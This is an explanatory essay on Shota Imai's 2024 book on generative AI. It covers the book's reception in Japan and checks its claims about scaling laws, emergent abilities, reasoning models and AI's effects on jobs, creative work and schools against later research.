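# Shota Imai's "How Generative AI Will Change the World" (2024): its claims and its reception in Japan

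## The book, its author and its Japanese readers

*How Generative AI Will Change the World* (*生成AIで世界はこう変わる*) is a short popular book by the Japanese AI researcher Shota Imai. The Japanese publisher SB Creative put it on sale on 7 January 2024, a little over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book explains generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video instead of only classifying or scoring data) to readers without technical training, then predicts how the technology will affect jobs, creative work and society.

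A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a large web of adjustable numerical connections. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a still hypothetical AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

### What is in the book

Imai's book is a shinsho, a small, cheap Japanese paperback for general non-fiction. It costs 990 yen with tax and runs to 256 pages (the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, lists 253). A public library in Tokyo's Shinjuku ward recorded it for visually impaired readers in March 2025, and the recording lasts seven hours and 45 minutes. The book is short enough for a commuter to finish in a week, so it is unlikely to argue every forecast at length.

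The library's catalogue record for Imai (2024), *生成AIで世界はこう変わる*, lists it as number 642 in the SB Shinsho series and gives five chapters. In translation they are:

1. The "generative AI revolution" as a turning point in history: is generative AI a threat to humanity or its saviour?
2. The technology behind generative AI: where does this fast-changing technology stand now?
3. Jobs that AI will eliminate and jobs that will remain: how can workers make generative AI their ally?
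4. The value of "creation" that AI calls into question: is generative AI a creative tool or a creator?
5. The future of humanity alongside generative AI: will it be the greatest revolution since humans acquired language?

The book's title makes a prediction, since *kō kawaru* means roughly "will change like this", though every chapter title ends in a question. The publisher's marketing also promises bold predictions from an up-and-coming researcher. Only the second chapter is mainly about how the technology works. None of the five chapter titles mentions AGI, although the last makes an ambitious comparison with the origin of language.

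The book also contains a conversation between Imai and his doctoral supervisor, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, about the skills and attitudes people will need in the age of generative AI.

The book is easily confused with the slides for a seminar Imai gave at Japan's finance ministry in June 2025. The slides circulate separately under the same title, *生成AIで世界はこう変わる*. Much of their content concerns systems that did not exist when the paperback went to press, such as the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and Google DeepMind's research agent AlphaEvolve. A prediction in the slides is therefore not evidence that the same prediction appears in the book. The slides are a good source on Imai's career, though they are Imai's own account.

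### From gaming to reinforcement learning

Imai was born in Kanazawa in 1994. By his own account, he ranked as high as seventh in the world in some competitive video games, and moved to AI because he felt he was running into the limits of the human brain.

At the University of Tokyo, Imai joined Matsuo's laboratory and worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores for them, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. He specialised in the multi-agent version, where several learners share one environment. This is harder because each learner's best move depends on what the others are doing, and their behaviour keeps changing as they learn. According to the author note in the library record, the arrival of ChatGPT turned his interest to the use of reinforcement learning in LLMs.

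Imai was still a doctoral student when the book came out in January 2024, and he received his doctorate in engineering two months later. The publisher's blurb introduces him through his supervisor, whom it describes as a leading AI researcher and the chair of the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council. This background is a respectable credential for explaining how the technology works, but a weaker one for predicting its effects on employment or the arts, where a specialist in reinforcement learning has no obvious advantage over anyone else who reads the surveys carefully.

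Imai also translated *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the field's standard textbook, into Japanese. His slides also list work on the *AI White Paper 2022* and the third edition of the official textbook for the G Test, a Japanese certificate examination in deep learning. He has taught deep reinforcement learning in the Matsuo laboratory's courses since 2020, and says he has helped teach more than 10,000 people about AI.

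Soon after the book came out, in July 2024, Imai founded GenesisAI, which he runs as president and chief executive. In 2025 he became a visiting professor at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST). By the time of his later talks, he had a commercial interest in AI that he did not have, at least in this form, when the book was published. This is another reason to consider the talks separately from the book, though not a reason to dismiss them.

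### A crowded shelf

Popular AI books in this format existed before ChatGPT. *AI Shinsei* (Kobayashi and Shinomoto, 2022), a pocket paperback on how to deal with the social changes that AI brings, came out three months before the chatbot. The number of such titles increased in 2023.

Two months before Imai's book, SB Creative published a similar one in the same series, Tomohiro Inoue's *AI失業* ("AI Unemployment", 2023, no. 634). Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University, asks in the subtitle how generative AI will take our jobs. His chapters move from industries to the Japanese economy as a whole, and then to whether humans and AI can coexist. Imai gives jobs one chapter out of five. A reader mainly interested in employment could reasonably have chosen Inoue's book, given his expertise in economics.

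Another economist, Yukio Noguchi, published *生成AI革命* ("The Generative AI Revolution") in the same month of 2024 as Imai's book. Its catalogue summary includes the question of whether unemployment in Japan would reach 25% if the country adopted the technology. This is a question in promotional copy, not a forecast, but it gives a sense of how dramatically these books were promoted. Imai's chapter on both the jobs that disappear and the jobs that remain looks rather restrained by comparison.

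Other titles were more practical. *How AI & the Humanities Work Together in the ChatGPT Era*, by Ryuji Noguchi (2023), offers business people without a technical education seven abilities to develop and 50 case studies. The publisher advertised this rival book with a recommendation from Matsuo, whose name also helped to introduce Imai. A few months after Imai's book, Yoichi Ochiai (2024) edited *生成AIが変える未来* ("The Future That Generative AI Will Change"), a 95-page illustrated overview that covers basic use, business, art and education.

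The most interesting comparison is with a book by Ichiro Sato, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics, that has almost the same title as Imai's. In a short note on the book, *How ChatGPT Will Change the World*, Sato (2024) says he covers the risks as well as the benefits because bookshops are full of works educating people about generative AI. He calls the technology incomplete. He says a chatbot simply strings words together by probability into plausible sentences, so users should expect many mistakes and not trust its output blindly.

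Sato then considers how someone could deliberately exploit such a system. A company might have a chatbot slip its own brand of seasoning into a recipe. An authoritarian state might offer its citizens a chatbot from which it has removed all inconvenient information. The second scenario works because users are satisfied with a ready answer and stop looking for the information behind it, so they never notice what is missing.

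An introductory guide from 2024, excerpted on gihyo.jp, describes text generators in nearly the same terms, as systems that learn by predicting the next word. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that this simple procedure, applied to enormous amounts of data, has produced general-purpose AI that can handle all sorts of tasks. Both descriptions of the training are fair, but describing the training goal cannot settle whether the resulting system is also simple. Sato's worries about hidden advertising and censorship do not depend on the answer, since a more capable chatbot would serve those purposes at least as well.

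Judging by their outlines, Imai and Sato differ in where they start. Sato begins with what companies and citizens should guard against, and Imai with a historical turning point that is already under way. Imai also planned to address the dangers, since he asks in his first chapter whether generative AI is a threat or a saviour, so it would be wrong to cast him as the enthusiast and Sato as the sceptic.

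Japanese publishers have since turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kodansha's *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ…まもなく始まる「AGI時代」の必読書* promotes a book on AGI as essential reading for people who find the idea of human extinction through AI absurd. It presents AGI as what comes after AI, and the "AGI era" as about to begin.

### Sales and reviews

In his seminar slides, Imai calls the book a bestseller with 100,000 copies and "the best-selling book at the University of Tokyo". He does not specify there whether the first figure counts copies printed or copies sold. He also gives no year or bookshop for the second claim, so it could refer to anything from one good month at a campus shop to a whole year. Even so, a cheap, timely paperback by a member of the university's best-known AI laboratory could plausibly have sold well on campus.

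The most substantial signed review is by Keita Takahashi (2025), an engineer at Nagoya University. His *生成AIとの付き合い方を考える* ("Thinking About How to Live with Generative AI") recommended the book in March 2025 for the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE), a Japanese professional society. Takahashi addresses students in particular. He writes that some people are unsettled that software so easily does work that seemed to need human creativity, while others see a dream technology that could change work and society for the better. He adds that students may be tempted to conclude that there is no point in studying hard once a chatbot can explain everything.

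He thinks the book gives readers with such thoughts a good overall picture of what generative AI is, how it is affecting daily life and what may come next. He praises the explanation of the main techniques, which avoids difficult theory and mathematics, and finds it easy to read and technically accurate throughout. On the social side, he notes that Imai draws on recent academic surveys and covers many fields, including programming, customer service, the arts and medicine. He recommends the book both to people with almost no background and to those who know a little and want to study the subject more deeply.

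Takahashi ends his review by asking how readers would feel if they now learned that generative AI had written it. He never reveals whether it did, and mentions only that the book deals with this sort of question too. The question is a neat way to make readers feel the problem of the fourth chapter. Many would probably feel cheated, though it is not obvious why a different author should make the review less useful.

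Takahashi's judgement that the explanations are accurate carries some weight because he is an academic writing for an engineering society. However, he was introducing the book to students, a task that favours books the reviewer already likes, and he does not disagree with Imai on any point. He also describes the range of Imai's predictions without assessing any of them, even though the book had been out for 14 months and a first check was possible.

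An early response from the blogger Tadashi Shigeoka (2024) is narrower still, taking career advice from the book rather than a forecast. Shigeoka wanted to know how a researcher from the Matsuo laboratory sees things, and posted his notes in *Reading Notes* on 24 February 2024, within the first weeks. The passage he picked out comes from the conversation with Matsuo and has little to do with AI. Shigeoka does not identify the speaker, who sounds very much like Imai, a former gamer. The speaker explains that winning at strategy games means finding a winning pattern early, that such a pattern usually consists of doing something extreme, and that the same holds in everyday life. Shigeoka's own one-sentence summary repeats the point about extreme action.

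Other signed reviews of the book are hard to find, especially critical ones. Two friendly notices are far too few to establish recurring praise or complaints. The lack of published criticism also does not mean that experts examined the predictions and agreed with them.

### Invitations

Imai became fairly prominent in the year and a half after publication. His slides list a conversation with the Akutagawa Prize-winning novelist Rie Kudan in February 2024, an appearance on a Nippon Television programme in May and an event with the former national football coach Takeshi Okada in June. He presented to an education ministry panel on generative AI in schools in August 2024. In April 2025 he appeared before the Diet, Japan's parliament, as an expert on a bill concerning the chipmaker Rapidus, and the finance ministry seminar followed two months later. He also lists himself as a contributor or adviser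 to the government's 2024 white paper on information and communications.

The book may not explain all this. Imai completed his doctorate and founded a company in the same months, and he came from the laboratory of the man who chaired the government's AI council. Any of these could have led a ministry to invite him, and we cannot tell from the order of events which one did.

Imai has also continued to receive invitations from outside government. In November 2026, Forbes JAPAN's *作家・円城塔とAI研究者・今井翔太が語る「AI、創作、そして『攻殻機動隊』」* (2026) brought Imai, then 32, together with Toh EnJoe, an Akutagawa Prize winner and a scriptwriter for the television anime *The Ghost in the Shell*, to discuss AI and creative work.

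## How the book explains language models and image generators

Takahashi notes that the book explains neural networks, Transformers and diffusion models without difficult mathematics, so the attention and noising formulas given here are additions to its account. In later slides, Imai reused a figure from the book when discussing emergent abilities and cited the book when discussing scaling laws.

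### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sadao Kurohashi (2024) illustrates this in *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか* with a sentence about measures against Japan's falling birthrate. During training, the model receives the start of the sentence and predicts the next token, then receives one more token and predicts again. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. After training, the model answers a question by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

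At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error, or loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.30 when p is one tenth. Training adjusts the network's connections to lower the average loss.

To guess well, the model has to use the right earlier words. In "Yuki put the melon in the fridge because it was warm", a good guess about the next sentence depends on linking "it" to the melon. The Transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, does this with a calculation called attention. Tamii (2023), in *Transformer/GPT*, a set of lecture slides from Osaka University, cites the original paper, *Attention Is All You Need* by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues (2017). Their formula is:

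Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes three lists of numbers for each token. The query (Q) works like a search term, the key (K) works like a label it can match, and the value (V) holds the information to pass on. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant one token is to another. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of the lists, keeps them from growing too large. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that add up to one, which the network uses to average the values.

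If "it" scores 2 against "melon" and 0 against "fridge", and we ignore the other words, softmax gives them weights of about 88% and 12%. The new representation of "it" then consists mostly of information about the melon. A large model does this many times in each of its dozens of layers. It learns to compute the scores through the same training on next-token prediction.

### Adding noise and removing it

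Most image generators of the book's period were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step until a picture remains. The gihyo.jp guide describes the training in plain words: developers add noise to an image little by little, and train the model on pairs of noisy and clean images. The usual formula, from Jonathan Ho and colleagues' *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), gives the noisy image at step t directly:

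xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise, and aₜ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, the noise value is −1.2, and aₜ = 0.64, then the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.08, and its original brightness is no longer visible.

The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the noise actually added. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, using a text description to guide the estimates. The rough layout emerges in the early steps, before the fine texture.

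### Does performance rise "without limit"?

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's loss falls as data, computation and model size grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. When neither data nor computation held the model back, they found:

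L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 with one billion parameters and 1.99 with ten billion. At the first loss, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, and at the second, among about seven. The improvement is reliable, but halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters.

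In his June 2025 finance ministry slides, Imai says that more data, computation and parameters raise performance "without limit" (*mugen ni*), following a power law. On that slide he cites both his own book and Kaplan and colleagues, though the book may not use the phrase.

The claim is wrong if it is about loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, but wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" because natural language has non-zero entropy, meaning that some of it would remain unpredictable even to a perfect predictor.

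Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put this limit into the formula, and Imai himself cited their paper in August 2024 to show that scaling laws also cover images and video:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, and x can be model size or computation. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, they estimated L∞ at 3.12. Their fit predicts a loss of about 3.14 for a billion-parameter model, so ten times the parameters would cut the loss by only about 0.3%. They could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of L∞ for language.

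Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated one with a formula that has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They put E, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text, at about 1.69. Kaplan's formula already predicts 1.67 at 100 billion parameters. The two teams used different text and tokens, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a curve without a floor clearly cannot continue forever. The exact value of E is also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published fit did not match the data, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit changed the numbers but kept the form of the equation.

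The floor (the irreducible loss) also affects the worked example. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) includes a test on six language models in which leaving it out changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. The 16% figure therefore summarizes Kaplan's curve well over the range he measured, but it doesn't reliably predict the gain from the next tenfold increase near the floor.

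Imai may have meant usefulness rather than loss, and there is some support for that reading. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the generation loss had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss may therefore carry a lot of meaning. But on this reading the power law no longer supports Imai's claim, because it was measured for loss across orders of magnitude of scale and does not imply unlimited improvement at useful tasks.

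### Emergent abilities

A language model's loss can improve steadily even when its performance on a task seems to improve suddenly. In his August 2024 education ministry slides, Imai defines emergence as new abilities appearing suddenly and discontinuously once a language model passes a certain number of parameters. He illustrates this with a figure from the book, which he based on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022).

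Wei and colleagues used a looser definition, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gave models from several families a few examples of a task in the prompt, then plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 68 billion, so the size at which arithmetic appears varies between model families.

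Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from the choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the grader gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 95%, to 77%. The score appears to jump even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves gradually.

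When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the sharp jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They produced apparent emergence in image networks, too, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

This objection explains a good deal, but the jumps still matter when an answer must be entirely correct, as with an account number in a money transfer. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also challenged the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by training loss instead of size and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with metrics that give partial credit.

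Imai's word "discontinuously" was already contested when his book came out, and the dispute remains open in a narrower form. Some of the jumps result from the choice of metric, some thresholds remain when the metric changes, and parameter count alone is a poor predictor of either. Yoshida (2026) still gives the older account in *テキスト生成の仕組み*, teaching slides from the University of Tokyo, defining emergence as a sudden rise in performance past a certain number of parameters or amount of computation. He adds that methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, now make small models stronger too.

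### Three weaknesses, revisited

The August 2024 slides also list three weaknesses of AI at the time. These come from the talk and may not be in the book.

Imai begins with hallucination, the production of false statements. He says researchers have found no way to eliminate it, and asks whether the way language models work makes hallucination unavoidable. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues partly answered this question in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model that has seen an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, at most once has no pattern to infer it from, so some errors follow from the statistics of training. But a system can decline to answer. Most tests discourage this by giving "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong guess.

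OpenAI published a comparison of two models alongside that paper. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while its share of correct answers was nearly the same as o4-mini's. Imai's first statement is correct, since 26% is far from zero. His suspicion that errors can't be eliminated is right only for a model that must always answer.

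Logical reasoning and calculation are next on the list of weaknesses, though Imai notes that they are improving rapidly through larger models, better prompts and external tools. This item is now the most outdated on the list. The same slides report an AI system at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level, each scoring 35 of 42 points. AI systems now also prove research-level conjectures.

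Complex movement has proved harder for robots. Imai gives the examples of skipping and using chopsticks, where engineers can build a robot to do the task but its skill does not carry over to others. He leaves open whether robots lack training data or current neural networks have the wrong structure. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence produced evidence for the data explanation with a robot model called π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It performed better in new homes as the number of training homes rose to about 100. However, it worked slowly and was still far less dexterous than a human. In June 2025, Imai named humanlike movement as one of the few things that arrive later than AI researchers predict.

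### Reinforcement learning moves to the core

By June 2025 Imai had revised his account of how models improve. He says earlier models had a lot of knowledge but failed at problems that require reasoning, and that larger training runs alone might not fix this. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better because their developers used reinforcement learning to make them reason for longer. Developers had previously used this technique mainly to adjust a model's outputs, for instance to make them more ethical, but were now using it to improve the model's core abilities.

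DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of attempted solutions to each problem, and a program rewards each attempt based on its final answer. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. An experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% correct on a single try at problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest.

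Imai's account of the "aha moment", when a model in training suddenly starts to interrupt and correct itself, is less solid. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek's base model already produced such self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue et al., 2025) found that, with hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On this view, the training mostly makes a model reliably find solutions it could already find by luck. That is still a large gain for a user who asks once, so Imai's revision is right about performance but may overstate how much of the ability is new.

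He also says "without limit" about thinking time, and the evidence against that claim is more direct. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, describes tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added.

### Japan's starting line

Imai concludes from scaling laws that progress may depend mainly on how much a developer can pay for data, computation and model size, and that difficult theory and clever algorithms may not matter much. He says Japan therefore had not even reached the starting line between 2022 and 2024, and he likens its nearly hundredfold gap in the number of AI chips to fighting fighter planes with bamboo spears.

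Hoffmann and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that money is nearly everything. They trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, but on far more text. Using the computation to train a smaller model on more text raised the score on a broad set of exam questions from Gopher's 60.0% to 67.6%.

Imai's hope for Japan relies on the same point. He says that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1, that most researchers hoped it had done so at a few hundredths of the cost, and that the company released both the model and its methods for others to use and adapt. He thinks Japan has met the preconditions for competing because of this openness and because training-time scaling is slowing down, and that it can use its technical skill and cultural capital at the front line of development. But seven slides earlier he says that training-time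 scaling raises performance without limit, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. The savings also need a caveat, because DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million covers the final training run of the underlying V3 model and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

Japanese companies quickly began building on open Chinese models. CyberAgent released a Japanese-language adaptation of a DeepSeek-R1 model in January 2025, within days of the original, and the Tokyo company ELYZA followed in May with a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Open models let these developers start much further along, but they depended on Chinese companies for the most expensive part of the work.

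At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are Chinese. Japan has reached the starting line in Imai's sense, but its models are not among the strongest.

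## Predictions for work, creative industries and education

### Which jobs shrink and which last

In discussing jobs, Imai distinguishes between technologies that substitute for human work and those that complement it, a distinction the Cabinet Office (2024) credits to his book in *AIで変わる労働市場* ("The Labour Market That AI Is Changing"). A substituting technology takes over a job or task completely, while a complementary one makes the work easier, raises productivity and may lead to new jobs. Economists drew this distinction long before Imai, but it is useful for general readers because a headline that AI can do half of someone's job fits both cases.

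The Cabinet Office then sorts occupations using a method from Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2024). The method measures how much AI's functions overlap with the skills a job needs. It also scores how much responsibility the job carries, how serious a mistake would be and how much of the work happens face to face. Jobs with a large overlap and low stakes are the easiest to replace. The examples below are the Cabinet Office's, not Imai's.

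| Group | Examples | Share of workers in advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly affected, easier to replace | Call-centre operators, accounting clerks, programmers, graphic designers | 32% |
| Strongly affected, more likely to be assisted | Doctors, judges, teachers, translators | 26% |
| Little affected | Firefighters, construction workers, plumbers | 42% |

In *生成AIが描く日本の職業の明暗とその対応策*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Takayuki Nitta (2024) estimated that AI would assist about 20% of workers in Japan and could replace about another 20%. Those it would assist tended to earn more than average, and those it could replace slightly less.

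The Cabinet Office warns that the two kinds of technology differ less in practice than in name. It borrows an example from Tomohiro Inoue's rival book, *AI失業*. A self-checkout till takes over one of a shop assistant's tasks, while the assistant still stocks the shelves and orders goods. The occupation still exists, but the shop may need fewer assistants.

Imai gave his own forecast in an interview with Keitaro Ito (2024), in *生成AIによって未来の仕事はどう変わる？*, a careers guide for high-school students that came out three months after the book. He expects AI to affect almost all office work, but he does not think it will simply take the jobs. He says people will still be needed because someone has to give the AI instructions, an expert has to catch its hard-to-spot falsehoods, and only a person can take responsibility for the result. He also expects many new jobs, and says nobody can yet know what they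 will be.

The argument from responsibility seems the most durable of these. AI agents, models that carry out many steps towards a goal, already need far fewer instructions than the chatbots of early 2024, and factual errors have become rarer. But responsibility protects a role better than the number of people in it. If one accountant can check and sign what five used to prepare, the other four may lose their jobs even though a human is still accountable.

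### The studies behind the forecast

Takahashi's review does not name the academic surveys the book draws on. The most likely survey on work is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which Japanese ministries also cite. In the guide, Ito seems to mean the same paper when telling students that 2023 research overturned the belief that AI mainly threatens routine jobs.

Eloundou and colleagues took a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. In the paper's central measure, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone is enough, half if it would need extra software built around the model, and zero otherwise:

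exposure = (E₁ + 0.5 × E₂) / N

Here E₁ and E₂ are the numbers of tasks in the first two categories, and N is the number of tasks in the occupation. If four of an occupation's 20 tasks need only a chatbot and eight need extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 4) / 20, or 40%.

By this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed. A chatbot alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, and a chatbot with extra software could speed up between 47% and 56%.

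None of these figures is a forecast of job losses. The Cabinet Office describes the exposed tasks as open to automation, whereas the labour ministry, in *新たなテクノロジー等を活用した労働生産性の向上* (2024), says only that they may change. The ministry's view is closer to the paper, which measured time saved and left open whether this would help workers or displace them. Ito's guide lists translators among the workers AI is likely to affect, while the Cabinet Office puts them among those AI will mostly assist.

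### What has happened to jobs since

The clearest sign of displacement so far comes from US payroll records, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and were absent where they mainly use it as an aid. This supports the distinction in Imai's book, although the study cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology.

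Other studies have found less disruption. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked official records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. However, its data stop in 2024, before capable agents were common. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in US unemployment among highly exposed workers, but tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in the results, though the finding on young workers does not favour the company.

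In Japan, unemployment stayed at about 2.5% in 2025, and employers complained more about labour shortages than surpluses. The labour ministry points out that the numbers of robots and jobs in Japanese manufacturing rose together between 1978 and 2017. It suggests that lifetime employment helped, since firms moved people to other work instead of dismissing them. If firms do the same with AI, the effect should show up first in graduate hiring, and a low unemployment rate would not reveal it.

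Imai's prediction that AI would change office work without simply abolishing it therefore looks reasonable so far. In the interview, however, he seems to have overlooked how the effects differ by age. He told high-school students that they were lucky to grow up with AI, but the American data suggest that people just starting out are the most exposed.

Imai had also become gloomier by June 2025. In the finance ministry slides, he expects agents to automate most work that can be completed digitally, which would give people more free time but also force them to face unemployment. This brings him closer to Inoue. In *AI失業は深刻化するか？* (2025), Inoue disputes economists' usual view that unemployment caused by new machines is local and temporary. He argues that AI becomes more like a person as engineers improve it, whereas a steam engine never does. If Inoue is right, the unknown new jobs Imai predicts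 are less reassuring, because AI might be able to do those too.

### What human-made work is worth

In the book's fourth chapter, Imai asks what creative work is worth once anyone can produce a polished picture. He gave a partial answer in his August 2024 slides for the education ministry. He expects society to go on valuing true experts and top performers whether or not AI outperforms them, as it already does in sport and in shogi, the Japanese form of chess. He also includes illustrators in this group.

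Shogi supports Imai's argument well, since programs have been stronger than the best professionals for years and fans still follow the human players. But those fans are paying to watch a contest between people. The comparison applies to illustration only when the buyer cares who drew the picture, and a company that needs one for a leaflet usually does not.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2023), a study of freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, provides some evidence against Imai on this point. After ChatGPT came out, writers and others in exposed fields won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Image generators had similar effects on design work after their release. A strong record gave freelancers no protection, and the best-rated ones may even have lost more. These freelancers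 are not stars in Imai's sense, but they are at the upper end of an ordinary market, the kind in which most professional creators work.

Takashi Uchiyama's *道具としてのAIとクリエイティブ産業の拡大* (2023) gives a fuller picture of the industry. He expects AI to draw in amateurs, some of whom will make excellent work and take jobs from paid staff. He also expects it to relieve professionals of tedious steps, with a person still making the final cut. Whether the industry grows depends on the balance between these effects and on whether beginners can still build a career. The concern about beginners fits the American data on young workers.

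Imai spoke with the novelist Rie Kudan in February 2024, a month after she won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, for *Tokyo-to Dojo-to* (*Sympathy Tower Tokyo*). She had caused a stir by telling reporters that generative AI had written about 5% of the text.

She later retracted most of that in an interview with Junichi Horimizu (2024), saying that the 5% remark was misleading and that she had copied only one sentence unchanged. That sentence opens a long answer that a fictional chatbot gives to the heroine. She had also asked ChatGPT how readers would react to a certain kind of character. She sees desire as one difference between people and AI, because she at least wants to express something.

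The copied sentence is a poor test of whether AI can replace a novelist, because Kudan used it to make a chatbot character sound like a machine. As Catherine Thorbecke (2025) recounts in *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art*, the heroine complains that the chatbot likes to "mansplain" and steals other people's words without shame. Kudan chose to use the blandness of the generated text as material. In 2025 she reversed the proportions with *影の雨*, a short story that is about 95% AI-generated. Readers were interested in the story largely because a prize-winning author had set up the experiment, which fits Imai's claim about top performers but is little evidence about everyone else.

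### The argument about schools

Imai presented his views on education to an education ministry panel on 8 August 2024, when it was revising the guideline on generative AI in schools. He argued that people cannot beat present or future AI at solving problems someone has already set, so their role will be to find the problems worth solving. He also said that once everyone has a powerful AI, differences in ability between people who are not true experts may stop mattering much, and others will judge them more by their trustworthiness, character and communication.

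Imai also says that as long as AI is a tool, its performance depends partly on the person using it. A chatbot's output varies greatly with who is using it, he says, whereas an image-recognition system or a game-playing program works equally well for a schoolchild and an AI researcher.

Imai therefore argues, perhaps unexpectedly for the head of an AI company, that schools should make sure pupils master compulsory-level knowledge (in Japan, up to about age 15) and add only a minimum of AI literacy. In his view, people need ability of their own to use AI well, and pupils without this basic knowledge cannot acquire expertise later. He rejects the popular argument that people who can use AI will take the jobs of those who cannot, and that schools should therefore put AI skills ahead of traditional subjects.

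Imai suggests that teachers have pupils use AI at the start of a unit and again at the end, so that pupils notice how much more they can do with it once they know the subject.

### Does AI level ability or reward it?

The two halves of this argument are in tension, because if AI makes differences in ability unimportant, it is unclear why pupils should work so hard to develop their abilities.

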